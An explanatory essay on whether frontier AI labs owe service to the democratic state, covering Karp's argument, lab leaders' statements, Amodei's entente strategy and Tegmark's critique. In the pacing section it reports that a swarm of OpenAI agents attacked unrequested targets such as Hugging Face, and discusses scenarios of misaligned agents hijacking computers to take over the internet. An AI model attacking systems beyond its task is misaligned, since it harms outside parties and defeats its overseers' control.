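# The duty to serve the democratic state, applied to frontier AI labs and a national AGI project

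## What is the service argument, and how does it reach AI labs?

The service argument is the claim that technologists have a duty to use their skills to serve the democratic state that protects them and made their work possible. Its best-known advocates are Alexander Karp, chief executive of the American defense software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs. Karp first directed the argument at technology firms that backed away from military contracts. From 2024, other writers and several company leaders applied it to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For a lab, the argument can mean staying ahead of foreign rivals, providing its models to the military, or letting elected government decide what happens to its technology. People who agree on one of these often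 disagree on another.

The argument took its present form in a dispute over Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that applies machine learning to reconnaissance imagery. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and Google did not renew the contract. A year later Microsoft employees objected to a contract for Army headsets, but Microsoft kept it. Karp's Washington Post op-ed, *Policy decisions should be made by elected representatives, not Silicon Valley*, contrasted Google's executives with young Marines, who do their jobs whether or not they agree with every mission. His New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), compared the choice facing AI engineers with the one the Manhattan Project's physicists faced over the atomic bomb. Karp and Zamiska published a book, *The Technological Republic*, in 2025. In April 2026 Palantir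 posted 22 points from it on X as *The Technological Republic, in brief*. The first is that Silicon Valley has a "moral debt" to the United States because it could not have prospered without the country. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, reported that the post had drawn 32 million views within days.

### The premises

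Karp and Zamiska do not set their case out in steps, but their writings contain an argument of this form:

1. Technologists have benefited from the state, which funded the research their industry grew out of and still protects them.
2. That state faces armed authoritarian rivals.
3. The technology these people build bears on who prevails.
4. Elected government has the authority to direct the nation's defense.
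5. Technologists therefore owe the state their service.

The evidence for the benefit is mostly historical. Karp and Zamiska recall that Fairchild, an early semiconductor company, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites from the late 1950s, and that for a time after the Second World War all of the Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, in what is now Silicon Valley. The Air Force supported the research behind "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper by the psychologist Joseph Licklider that anticipated early forms of AI. Karp and Zamiska derive an "affirmative obligation" to support the state from this history. They also argue, in an excerpt that The Free Press ran in February 2025, that engineers who refuse military work still benefit today from a peace that rests on the same military's threat of force. This accuses the engineers of free-riding, which means sharing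 in a good that others do the work of providing. Political philosophers have long disputed whether a benefit that nobody asked for can create an obligation, but most of what follows does not depend on the answer.

Some critics dispute Karp and Zamiska's account of technology firms retreating from government work. According to *Our Straussian Techocracy* (Liberties, 2026), every large technology firm works with the US government, and together they hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts. It argues that Google and Palantir differ more in brand than in values, since both answer to shareholders. If this is right, Karp and Zamiska have exaggerated the retreat they want to reverse, though engineers might still have a duty to do the government work their firms already sell. Palantir also gains directly when people accept the service argument. Karp acknowledges that his company has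 a stake in the debate and holds that its interests and the country's are fundamentally aligned. His stake is a reason to check his claims about threats and spending carefully, but it does not make them false.

Karp's reasoning about rivals and technology is based on deterrence. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power, so a state that can credibly threaten force may not have to use it. Karp argues that hard power in this century will rest on software, and that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever American engineers decide. Karp and Zamiska think the US government has been slow to see this. They note that the Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 percent of a proposed budget of $886 billion.

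The American Conservative's review, *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025), shares much of this outlook and welcomes closer work between technology firms and the Pentagon, but objects that the book contains no meaningful criticism of American foreign policy, including the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The value of willing service depends on the policy it supports. The reviewer draws a comparison with the British upper classes of 1914, who served in the First World War and suffered terrible losses, in his view to no good end.

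Karp answers with the premise about authority, that engineers need not approve of the policy because choosing it is not their job. In a 2020 letter accompanying Palantir's filing to go public, he wrote that people in Silicon Valley may know more than most about software but "do not know more about how society should be organized or what justice requires" (quoted in Fortune's *Palantir's filing to go public invokes patriotism and attacks Silicon Valley*, 2020). By the same reasoning, the seventh point of the 2026 manifesto holds that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and likewise with software, while citizens go on debating whether the Marine should be abroad at all.

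The argument is most open to challenge here, even from sympathetic readers. Dessauer, a professor of national security law, asks in a largely admiring review, *America's Discontent with Democracy*, when refusing to cooperate with the government might itself be patriotic, and cites Henry David Thoreau's opposition to the Mexican-American War. The critic in *Liberties* adds that presidents invoke emergencies to get around due process, and that the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026 without congressional approval. If the government's authority comes from elections and law, an order does not carry all of that authority merely because an official gave it. Karp accepts at least one limit of this kind, saying that no company leader should knowingly allow illegal use of a product.

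### What changes when the technology is AGI

Karp and Zamiska mostly scorn engineers who build photo-sharing and food delivery apps. That complaint doesn't fit frontier labs well, because few people think their work is trivial. Instead, the book faults OpenAI for prohibiting "military and warfare" uses when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, even as it sold its technology to makers of consumer goods. OpenAI changed its policy in early 2024, and by the time Dessauer reviewed the book, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all announced work with the US military. Few leading labs still refused such work outright, so the remaining question was on what terms they would cooperate.

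The labs also differ from earlier defense suppliers in what they are trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans, although since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because, as Karp says in his 2023 essay, nobody fully understands why today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) produce the answers they do.

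AGI might decide the contest between states instead of just making one side stronger. The weapons that Karp and Zamiska describe, such as drone swarms and targeting software, would strengthen an army, but an opponent could copy them or find a defense. Deterrence, as Schelling describes it, depends on each side still being able to hurt the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the government to run the effort, predicts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AGI will be "an utterly decisive military technology". If he is right, the first state to control AGI might not need to bargain, so states have a far stronger reason to build it first than to build a better rifle. A rival would then have an equally strong reason to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeded. This reasoning depends on Aschenbrenner's forecast about a technology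 that did not exist when he made the forecast.

AGI might also harm everyone, including its builders and the state that ordered it. A rifle mostly endangers whoever is in front of it, and more rifles usually make a country better armed, but a powerful AI system that its developers have failed to align could be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. Karp mentions a prediction, published in Time, that building an overly powerful AI under present conditions would kill every human being, and he calls such concerns "not unjustified". He still rejects a halt to development, arguing that adversaries would carry on.

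That reply gives a reason to doubt that an American halt would remove the danger, but it does not show that American speed would reduce it, and a lab that rushed an unsafe system to the government would not be serving the country. Karp does want technical and legal barriers to keep AI programs from connecting themselves to electrical grids, air traffic control, and defense and intelligence networks, and he wants the machine to remain subordinate to its creator. But he does not say how to maintain such barriers for AI weapons, which would presumably have to operate inside defense networks.

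The last change is that a firm that alone controlled AGI, unlike one that sells rifles, might become a rival to the government. Torenberg (2026) illustrates this with an invented history in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 1945, a private corporation has built two atomic bombs, and President Truman wants to buy them to avoid an invasion of Japan, for which planners expect casualties in the millions. The corporation instead offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population center. It keeps its own arsenal and the means to override the switch. Torenberg grants that the US government will not always be the most responsible steward of a new invention, but he argues that anyone who objects to government control of such a weapon has to explain why somebody else deserves that power.

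The story is effective because Truman's complaint doesn't depend on the corporation owing the public anything. He objects to a private board having a veto over the war, and that objection would be just as good if the corporation had never received public money. It is less clear how well the comparison fits today's labs. Torenberg makes it conditional on AI being what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it is, and a general AI model has many ordinary uses that a bomb does not. Even if the comparison holds, it supports public control of the weapon more strongly than unconditional control by whoever holds executive office, since Congress and the courts could also set conditions.

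### The duties to lead, to supply and to defer

"Service" covers three different obligations here. A duty to lead requires labs to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian rivals in AI. A duty to supply requires them to provide their models to the military and intelligence agencies. A duty to defer requires them to let elected government decide how the technology is used or controlled.

These duties rest on different parts of the argument. A person could accept the duty to lead without believing that engineers owe anybody anything, because a world in which democracies hold the advantage seems safer or freer. The duty to supply depends most on the supposed debt, and it is closest to what Karp and Zamiska mean when they write about Marines and rifles. The duty to defer rests on the authority of elected government, so it would bind a company even in a world without hostile powers, as tax law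 does.

Suppose a lab sells a model to a defense ministry under a contract that forbids its use in weapons that fire without human approval. This is a usage restriction, a limit that a developer sets, by contract or technical means, on what customers may do with its model. The ministry asks the lab to remove it. One executive refuses but wants to keep the contract. She accepts a duty to supply the government but not a duty to defer to it, at least on this question. A colleague would rather give up the contract than dictate terms to an elected government, so he accepts only the duty to defer. Both may agree that the lab should keep building the best models in the world. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head in February 2026, was over similar conditions.

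Karp's position in the op-ed is closer to the colleague's than his later language of debt might suggest. "No company should have to work for the government," he wrote. He objected to firms that take lucrative military or law enforcement contracts and then distance themselves from the government. By 2025 he and Zamiska were writing of an affirmative obligation to take part in the nation's defense, which is much harder to reconcile with a company's freedom to refuse government work.

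The duty to defer to elected government can also conflict with the duty to lead. A government might order every lab to slow down or stop, perhaps because it feared the technology more than it feared the foreign rival. A lab would have to comply if it put the duty to defer first, even with a foreign competitor close behind. Putting the duty to lead first would give it grounds to resist. Karp has argued both against a halt and for leaving consequential policy decisions to elected representatives and judges. He has not said which view should prevail if those representatives voted for a halt.

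## How did the heads of AI companies argue that democracies must lead?

Between July 2024 and March 2025, leaders at OpenAI, Meta and Google published statements arguing that democracies should stay ahead in AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for a coalition of democracies in essays from the same period. All the statements asserted a duty to lead, and most also included an offer to supply the government, but none accepted a general duty to defer to it. Several included requests for government help.

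### Altman's two futures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his case in a Washington Post op-ed on July 25, 2024, *Who will control the future of AI?* Altman described two possible futures, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, and wrote that "there is no third option." In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and open access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments or movements use AI to entrench and expand their power.

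Altman argued that the United States was ahead but could lose its lead, because authoritarian governments were willing to spend enormous sums to overtake it. China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. If such governments got ahead, he wrote in passages that Axios quoted, they would force American and other companies to hand over user data, and develop new ways of spying on their own citizens and attacking other countries' computers. He concluded that the nations and technologists with a lead have a responsibility to keep AI on the democratic path.

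Altman bases this responsibility on being ahead, whereas Karp describes a debt. Altman credits the American political system with giving companies and researchers the freedom to innovate, but he does so to explain why the country leads, and he doesn't say that anyone has to repay it. On that basis, a French lab in the same position would have the same responsibility, and an American lab that had fallen far behind might not.

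He then made four requests. First, he wanted government and industry to develop better security, so that hackers could not steal training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. Second, he wanted many more data centers and power plants. Third, he wanted a "commercial diplomacy" policy that would clarify export controls and specify which chips and data could be kept in data centers abroad. Fourth, he wanted new institutions to set global norms. He cited as examples the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the body the US government set up in 1998 to standardize how people navigate the internet.

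Altman's argument is weakest in claiming that there are only two options. His first future combines a democratic lead with widely shared benefits, but a democracy could lead and keep the benefits for a few companies, or use AI to watch its own citizens. Rival states could also agree on limits. Altman's fourth request, for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, allows for this, since Russia and China both belong to that agency and an AI version would achieve little without them.

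According to MLex, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that only two countries can build AI at scale, which would give the two-way choice a factual basis. He may be right, but other countries still choose which AI to use, and they don't always pick one side. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* described governments across the Middle East and Asia running both Chinese models and Meta's Llama on their own machines, because local rules stopped them from sending data to services abroad.

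### Offers to supply

OpenAI (2024) added the duty to supply the state in October, on the day the White House released a National Security Memorandum on AI. The company repeated that democracies should lead and agreed with the White House that chips, power and data centers were essential to this. It described its work on cyber defense with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and said it saw opportunities to do more with the national laboratories. But OpenAI kept the decision about what help to give. It still prohibited anyone from using its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and its own staff would review each proposed national security use.

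The following month, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, came closer to Karp's language of debt. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote that Meta "owes its success in no small part" to American enterprise and democratic values, and wanted to play its part in the country's security. He announced that Meta was making Llama available to US defense and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it.

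Clegg expected the world to settle on an open standard for AI, much as it had with the Linux and Android operating systems, whether or not the United States took part. He wanted that standard to be American because industry and finance everywhere would build on it. Meta mainly needed the government not to interfere. In comments to the Commerce Department that March, it had warned that a "restrictive approach" to sharing models might let foreign technology become the global norm, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024) reported.

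Open release weakens this kind of lead, because rivals can download the model too. On November 1, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by calling for a law that could effectively prohibit such releases. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, nonetheless agreed with Meta about the goal in *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024).

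Altman and Clegg were partly talking about different kinds of lead. Altman wanted American systems to stay the most capable, so he saw the theft of weights as a threat to national security. Clegg considered it a national service to give weights away, because he wanted the rest of the world to build on American systems. Altman also saw open models as a way to strengthen alliances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*. Still, each man emphasized the kind of lead that suited how his company distributed its best models.

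Google's statement was the briefest. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, announced new AI principles that dropped the company's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. They wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not mention the weapons pledge or explain why competition had made it obsolete. Google accepted a duty to lead and some duty to supply democratic governments, but not a duty to defer to them, because it would still judge for itself whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

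In their post, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, but they asked the government for nothing and did not weigh the safety risk of a race. Hassabis then told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. Google made its requests a month after the post, in a separate submission where it argued that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data", according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025).

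### OpenAI's requests in March 2025

The Trump administration had invited proposals for an AI Action Plan, its national strategy for the technology. Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI with a 15-page submission. He pointed to R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that America's lead was narrowing, although he judged it at best equal to several American models. He asked the government to:

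- protect companies that joined a voluntary federal program from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models;
- preserve AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted works under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent;
- support data center construction with tax credits, loans and commitments to buy computing power, and speed up permits for energy projects;
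- ease chip export limits for countries that committed to democratic AI principles, and coordinate bans on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei chips;
- fund custom models trained on classified data, and give labs faster security clearances.

Under the last request, companies would be paid to do what the duty to supply requires of them. The submission is harder to classify on deference. Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws, and a company that lobbies Congress and then obeys it is still letting elected government decide. But he wanted elected government to impose less on companies like his, and the federal program he proposed instead was voluntary.

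### From a national lead to help for a company

Someone who agrees that democracies should lead could still reject every item on Lehane's list. Each measure is justified only if it is plausible that it would extend the country's lead, that companies wouldn't do the same thing without help, and that the gain is worth what other people give up.

Faster permits do fairly well on this test. Lehane said that new transmission lines can take ten years or more, and no lab can fix that by itself. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger thezvi attacked most of the submission but supported faster approvals for power lines and energy projects. He rejected the tax incentives because he thought private investors would happily pay for data centers once the permits were granted.

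The case for the copyright request is weaker. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use, the race would be "effectively over". thezvi thought the legal position was defensible but called this prediction absurd, since losing some percentage of the training data would not decide the race. Even if access to the data were vital, the companies could pay for it. He favors mandatory licensing, like the system for playing music on the radio, in which owners could not refuse to let labs train on their work but would be paid for it. An interest in national leadership might justify giving labs access to the data without justifying free access.

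Lehane objected that state laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones. As thezvi pointed out, every industry could say this about every rule. OpenAI's position has since changed. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) backed frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and said federal law should override such laws only once a comprehensive national framework was in place. It wanted that framework to require federal testing of the most capable models. The state laws it now supports focus on transparency, incident reports and accountability, and OpenAI may consider them lighter than SB 1047, the failed California bill that Lehane cited in 2025. But it evidently no longer thinks that American leadership requires early relief from all such laws.

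Critics took the requests as a sign that the patriotic argument served commercial interests. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said that every emerging technology sector presents itself as essential to American power and therefore deserving of subsidy. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell noted that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it. The Decoder found Altman's fears about authoritarian AI reasonable, but thought his proposals read like a wish list for OpenAI's profits.

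According to thezvi, John Pressman argued in OpenAI's defense that the administration had asked how America could get ahead and stay ahead, so OpenAI naturally answered in those terms. That excuses the tone more than the content. A better defense is that someone who stands to gain from a claim may still be right. A utility that profits from new power lines can be correct that the grid needs them. But it would probably say so whether or not it was true, so the claim needs independent evidence. Lehane's case for faster permits has some support from a hostile critic, but his claim that copyright would settle the race rests mostly on his own word.

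### What "democratic AI" means

Lehane and Altman both said that democratic AI must prevail, but the Christian Science Monitor (2025) called the meaning of "democratic AI" "elusive". The company statements use the phrase, or the related word "democratize", in at least three senses.

The narrowest meaning of "democratic AI" is AI built in a democracy, which in practice means the United States. A security paper from OpenAI described a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to applications (Hendrix, 2025, *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*). The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, summarized the idea as "What is democratic AI? American AI" in an article that QOSHE reposted as *Whose National Security?*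 (2025). If the phrase meant only this, the claim that democratic AI should prevail would just mean that American companies should prevail.

Others mean AI that is widely available. In its paid message *AI for all*, Meta said that open source "democratizes access" to advanced technology. OpenAI's 2026 policy agenda also lists "democratization" first among its principles, and explains it as resisting the concentration of power in a few hands. But wide availability does not always serve democracies, since it also benefited the Chinese military researchers who used Llama. A model that only cleared American officials can use may still serve a democracy, even though it is not available to its citizens.

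Democratic AI can also mean AI that voters govern through the institutions they elect. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI acknowledges that it "is not elected" and says it can help democratic oversight bodies understand how agencies use AI. This sense gives the best reason for wanting a democracy to lead, because citizens can remove a government that abuses the technology, but the argument then depends on whether they still can. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament whom Hendrix quotes, argues that American technology companies are helping to undermine democracy and the rule of law by supporting the Trump administration. In 2026 Vox asked what would remain of the case for racing if authoritarian surveillance became normal in the United States.

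OpenAI's fullest definition doesn't fully match any of these. OpenAI (2025) gave three examples of democratic principles for AI: people's freedom to choose how they use it, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". The examples don't include voting or public oversight. Lehane's version also rules out governments using AI to threaten or coerce other states, which is hard to reconcile with deterrence and awkward in a document that offers custom models for national security.

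OpenAI soon tested its definition with a data center project in the United Arab Emirates, announced in May 2025. It was the company's first partnership under a program to help other countries build AI infrastructure, which OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described as "rooted in democratic values". The Emirates' government is unelected, and Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, had just placed the country among the worst in the world. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told Fortune (2025) that the company would provide "the engine" and partner governments "the steering", which in this case would leave the steering to an unelected government.

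Valentin Weber, who studies China's technology exports at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Computer Weekly that American involvement would reduce the country's adoption of Chinese technology, though Chinese AI already in its surveillance systems would stay for some time. Jan Völkel, who monitors political change in the region, expected the government to use modern technology to control its citizens. Both predictions could be right. The project may well help the United States lead, but in 2024 Altman presented American leadership as the alternative to a world in which authoritarian governments use AI to hold on to power.

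## What is the entente strategy, and could it work?

Altman, Clegg and Lehane argued that democracies should lead in AI, but they said much less about what a democracy should do with its lead. Amodei proposed a fuller plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mainly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, then share the benefits with states that join. He called this the entente strategy. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a critique of the strategy, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark writes that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, uses the same name, and that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

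The passage that Tegmark quotes from Amodei contains six steps:

1. The democracies secure their supply chain for AI.
2. They scale up quickly, training more capable models with more computing power.
3. They block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. They use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
5. They offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for support in promoting democracy.
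6. The remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. The lead could be temporary, as long as the coalition used it to reach a settlement before its rivals caught up.

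### How Amodei developed the plan

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei focused on chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, and if China got them too, both countries would have such AI. He thought China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If export controls kept the chips out of China, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

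DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide purchases of that size, but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth of chips. In a footnote, he wrote that he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should still benefit from AI in science and medicine.

A year later, Amodei set limits on what the democracies themselves could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to the 2024 essay, he ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of AI companies. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defense "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries."

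Under that rule, he rejected domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He didn't think existing law was enough to prevent mass surveillance, because the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, then use AI to work out from the recordings which citizens were loyal. He was less strict about fully autonomous weapons, which democracies might need to defend themselves, but he feared that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

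In mid-2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses, coordinate their safety rules, and reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards.

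Amodei accepts the duty to lead, and he says Anthropic supplies the military and intelligence agencies because of the need to resist autocracies. He accepts the duty to defer only in part: in the same policy essay, he wanted the government to have power to block dangerous models, but only for four named risks and with protection against political favoritism.

### Is a slower pace a reversal?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry in September to slow down. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could use a network of hijacked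 computers to take over the entire internet.

Under his proposal, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though compliance would be hard to verify. He said none of this meant halting training.

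In January he had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that even if every company in a democracy agreed to slow down, authoritarian countries would keep going. But the essay also left room for "slight moderation". If chip controls held the autocracies back for a few years, democracies could use that buffer to build AI more carefully and still stay comfortably ahead. By September he was asking for an agreement to slow down, which would use that buffer.

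So the two 2026 essays agree on what a lead is for, but September's is hard to reconcile with the 2024 advice to scale quickly. Amodei also wants diplomacy to start earlier. In the original plan, adversaries would come to terms after the coalition had isolated them, but he now wants governments to seek an agreement while the contest is still going on. He explains the change by what happened in 2026 and by what researchers could now do with extra time. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. His change of mind about speed is reasonable if he is right about the evidence. On his new view, a lab can fulfil a duty to lead by keeping enough of a lead, without going as fast as it can.

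Whether the United States could slow down and still keep its lead depends on the size of the gap. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give an extra year or two. In January 2025 he judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If the gap were still that small, the delay would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too. He had expected export controls to widen the gap in computing power. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still supports them, along with measures against model theft and unauthorized distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Those measures matter more when the leader slows down, since a rival that can copy its models catches up sooner.

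Outside observers disagree about how much room the West has to slow down. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thought China was too far behind for the proposal to threaten the Western lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit whoever was ahead. Amodei's first step partly answers this objection, because it lets outsiders check Anthropic before anyone else has to agree, and he wants governments to make other labs allow the same checks. That step doesn't answer Karpf's main question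 of whether the industry should set its own pace at all.

### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark rejects the plan because it calls for democracies to scale quickly. He argues that if nobody can control AGI, the first coalition to build it loses along with everyone else. That would make the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners on safety to win.

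Tegmark's argument depends on his prediction that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He points out that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which may not change what they would do if they had the chance. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, coding tools and other software, and says research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. The leading companies devote far less to control than to capability. These are reasons to doubt that a solution will come in time, but they don't show that control is impossible, and Tegmark doesn't claim it is.

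As an alternative, Tegmark proposes "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards. They would forbid AGI until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, as regulators already require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to follow.

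The two governments wouldn't have to trust each other at first, because neither gains from a system it can't control. But both would have to believe that AGI is uncontrollable, and keep believing it even if each suspected the other was close to finding a way to control it.

Amodei doesn't share Tegmark's pessimism. In the January 2026 essay he called misalignment a real risk but denied that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable. He argued that people who build AI systems have learned to distrust neat theories about how those systems will behave. According to Anthropic's research, models absorb a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text and don't simply pursue one goal at any cost. He accepted that some of these personalities could be destructive.

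### What a lead would buy

Supporters of the entente can reply that a lead would give the coalition time to solve the control problem. A coalition two years ahead could spend one of those years on testing and alignment and still be ahead. If it were level with its rival, the same year of work would put it behind.

For the reply to succeed, the coalition has to know roughly how far ahead it is, and its leaders have to spend that time on safety. They would be tempted to press on instead, because a temporary lead might become durable if the leader used its AI to build better AI, as Amodei himself argued in 2025. The labs inside the coalition would also have to slow down together, since any lab that paused alone could lose its place to a competitor. Alberto reported that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's proposal. But Amodei says that some useful forms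 of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reported Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins".

An extra year or two must also be enough to solve much of the problem. Amodei describes current models as a gold mine for research on this, and he may well be right that researchers can learn far more from them than from the models of 2023. But those lessons only help if the next generation of models fails in similar ways.

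Being first to build AGI might not be fatal if the developer built it inside a secure laboratory and studied it there before deciding whether to release it. The July attack is a reason for caution about this plan, because OpenAI's agents went after outside targets while they were supposed to be working on something else.

Tegmark must assume that the extra time a lead provides would be too short, or that whoever leads would waste it. He must also assume that losing control of AI is a worse or more likely danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent and thinks AI-enabled dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction could reasonably want to race, but someone who puts the chance at 90 percent would not, however much they feared the Chinese government.

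By September 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards Tegmark. He accepted that AI development could outrun people's ability to control it, and a few months earlier he had written that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weapons-grade nuclear material and need much stricter rules than he was proposing. But in the meantime he would still keep building under supervision, whereas Tegmark would require developers to prove safety first.

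### Who would hold power in the coalition?

Amodei promises each member full authority over its own affairs. He doesn't say who would decide how the coalition used its military superiority. In practice that might be Washington, since most frontier labs are American. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the DeepSeek essay's choice as between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese. Amodei's own wording is less blunt and includes America's allies, but in September he too wrote of preserving the United States' lead.

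The allies have influence early in the plan. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment for producing them, so the United States cannot easily cut off China's supply on its own. The allies' influence could shrink once powerful AI exists. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. An ally without a frontier model of its own would be in that weaker position and would depend on American goodwill for access to one.

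The ban on AI-powered repression has the same problem. Amodei thinks democracies might turn AI against their own people, and he says some of the safeguards against this are already eroding. But he doesn't say who would judge whether the United States had kept to the coalition's standards, and the other members could hardly expel the country whose companies supply the models. To actually share power, the coalition would need arrangements that Amodei hasn't described, such as running copies of the best models in several member countries or giving members a vote on the models' military use.

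### Would a rival wait?

The plan also needs adversaries to hold back while the coalition gains military superiority. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country against powerful AI, which might locate the country's submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. A state that expected to lose its deterrent within a few years might sabotage data centers or steal model weights while it still had one, and China could move against Taiwan. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a decisive weapon gives adversaries the same motive for sabotage.

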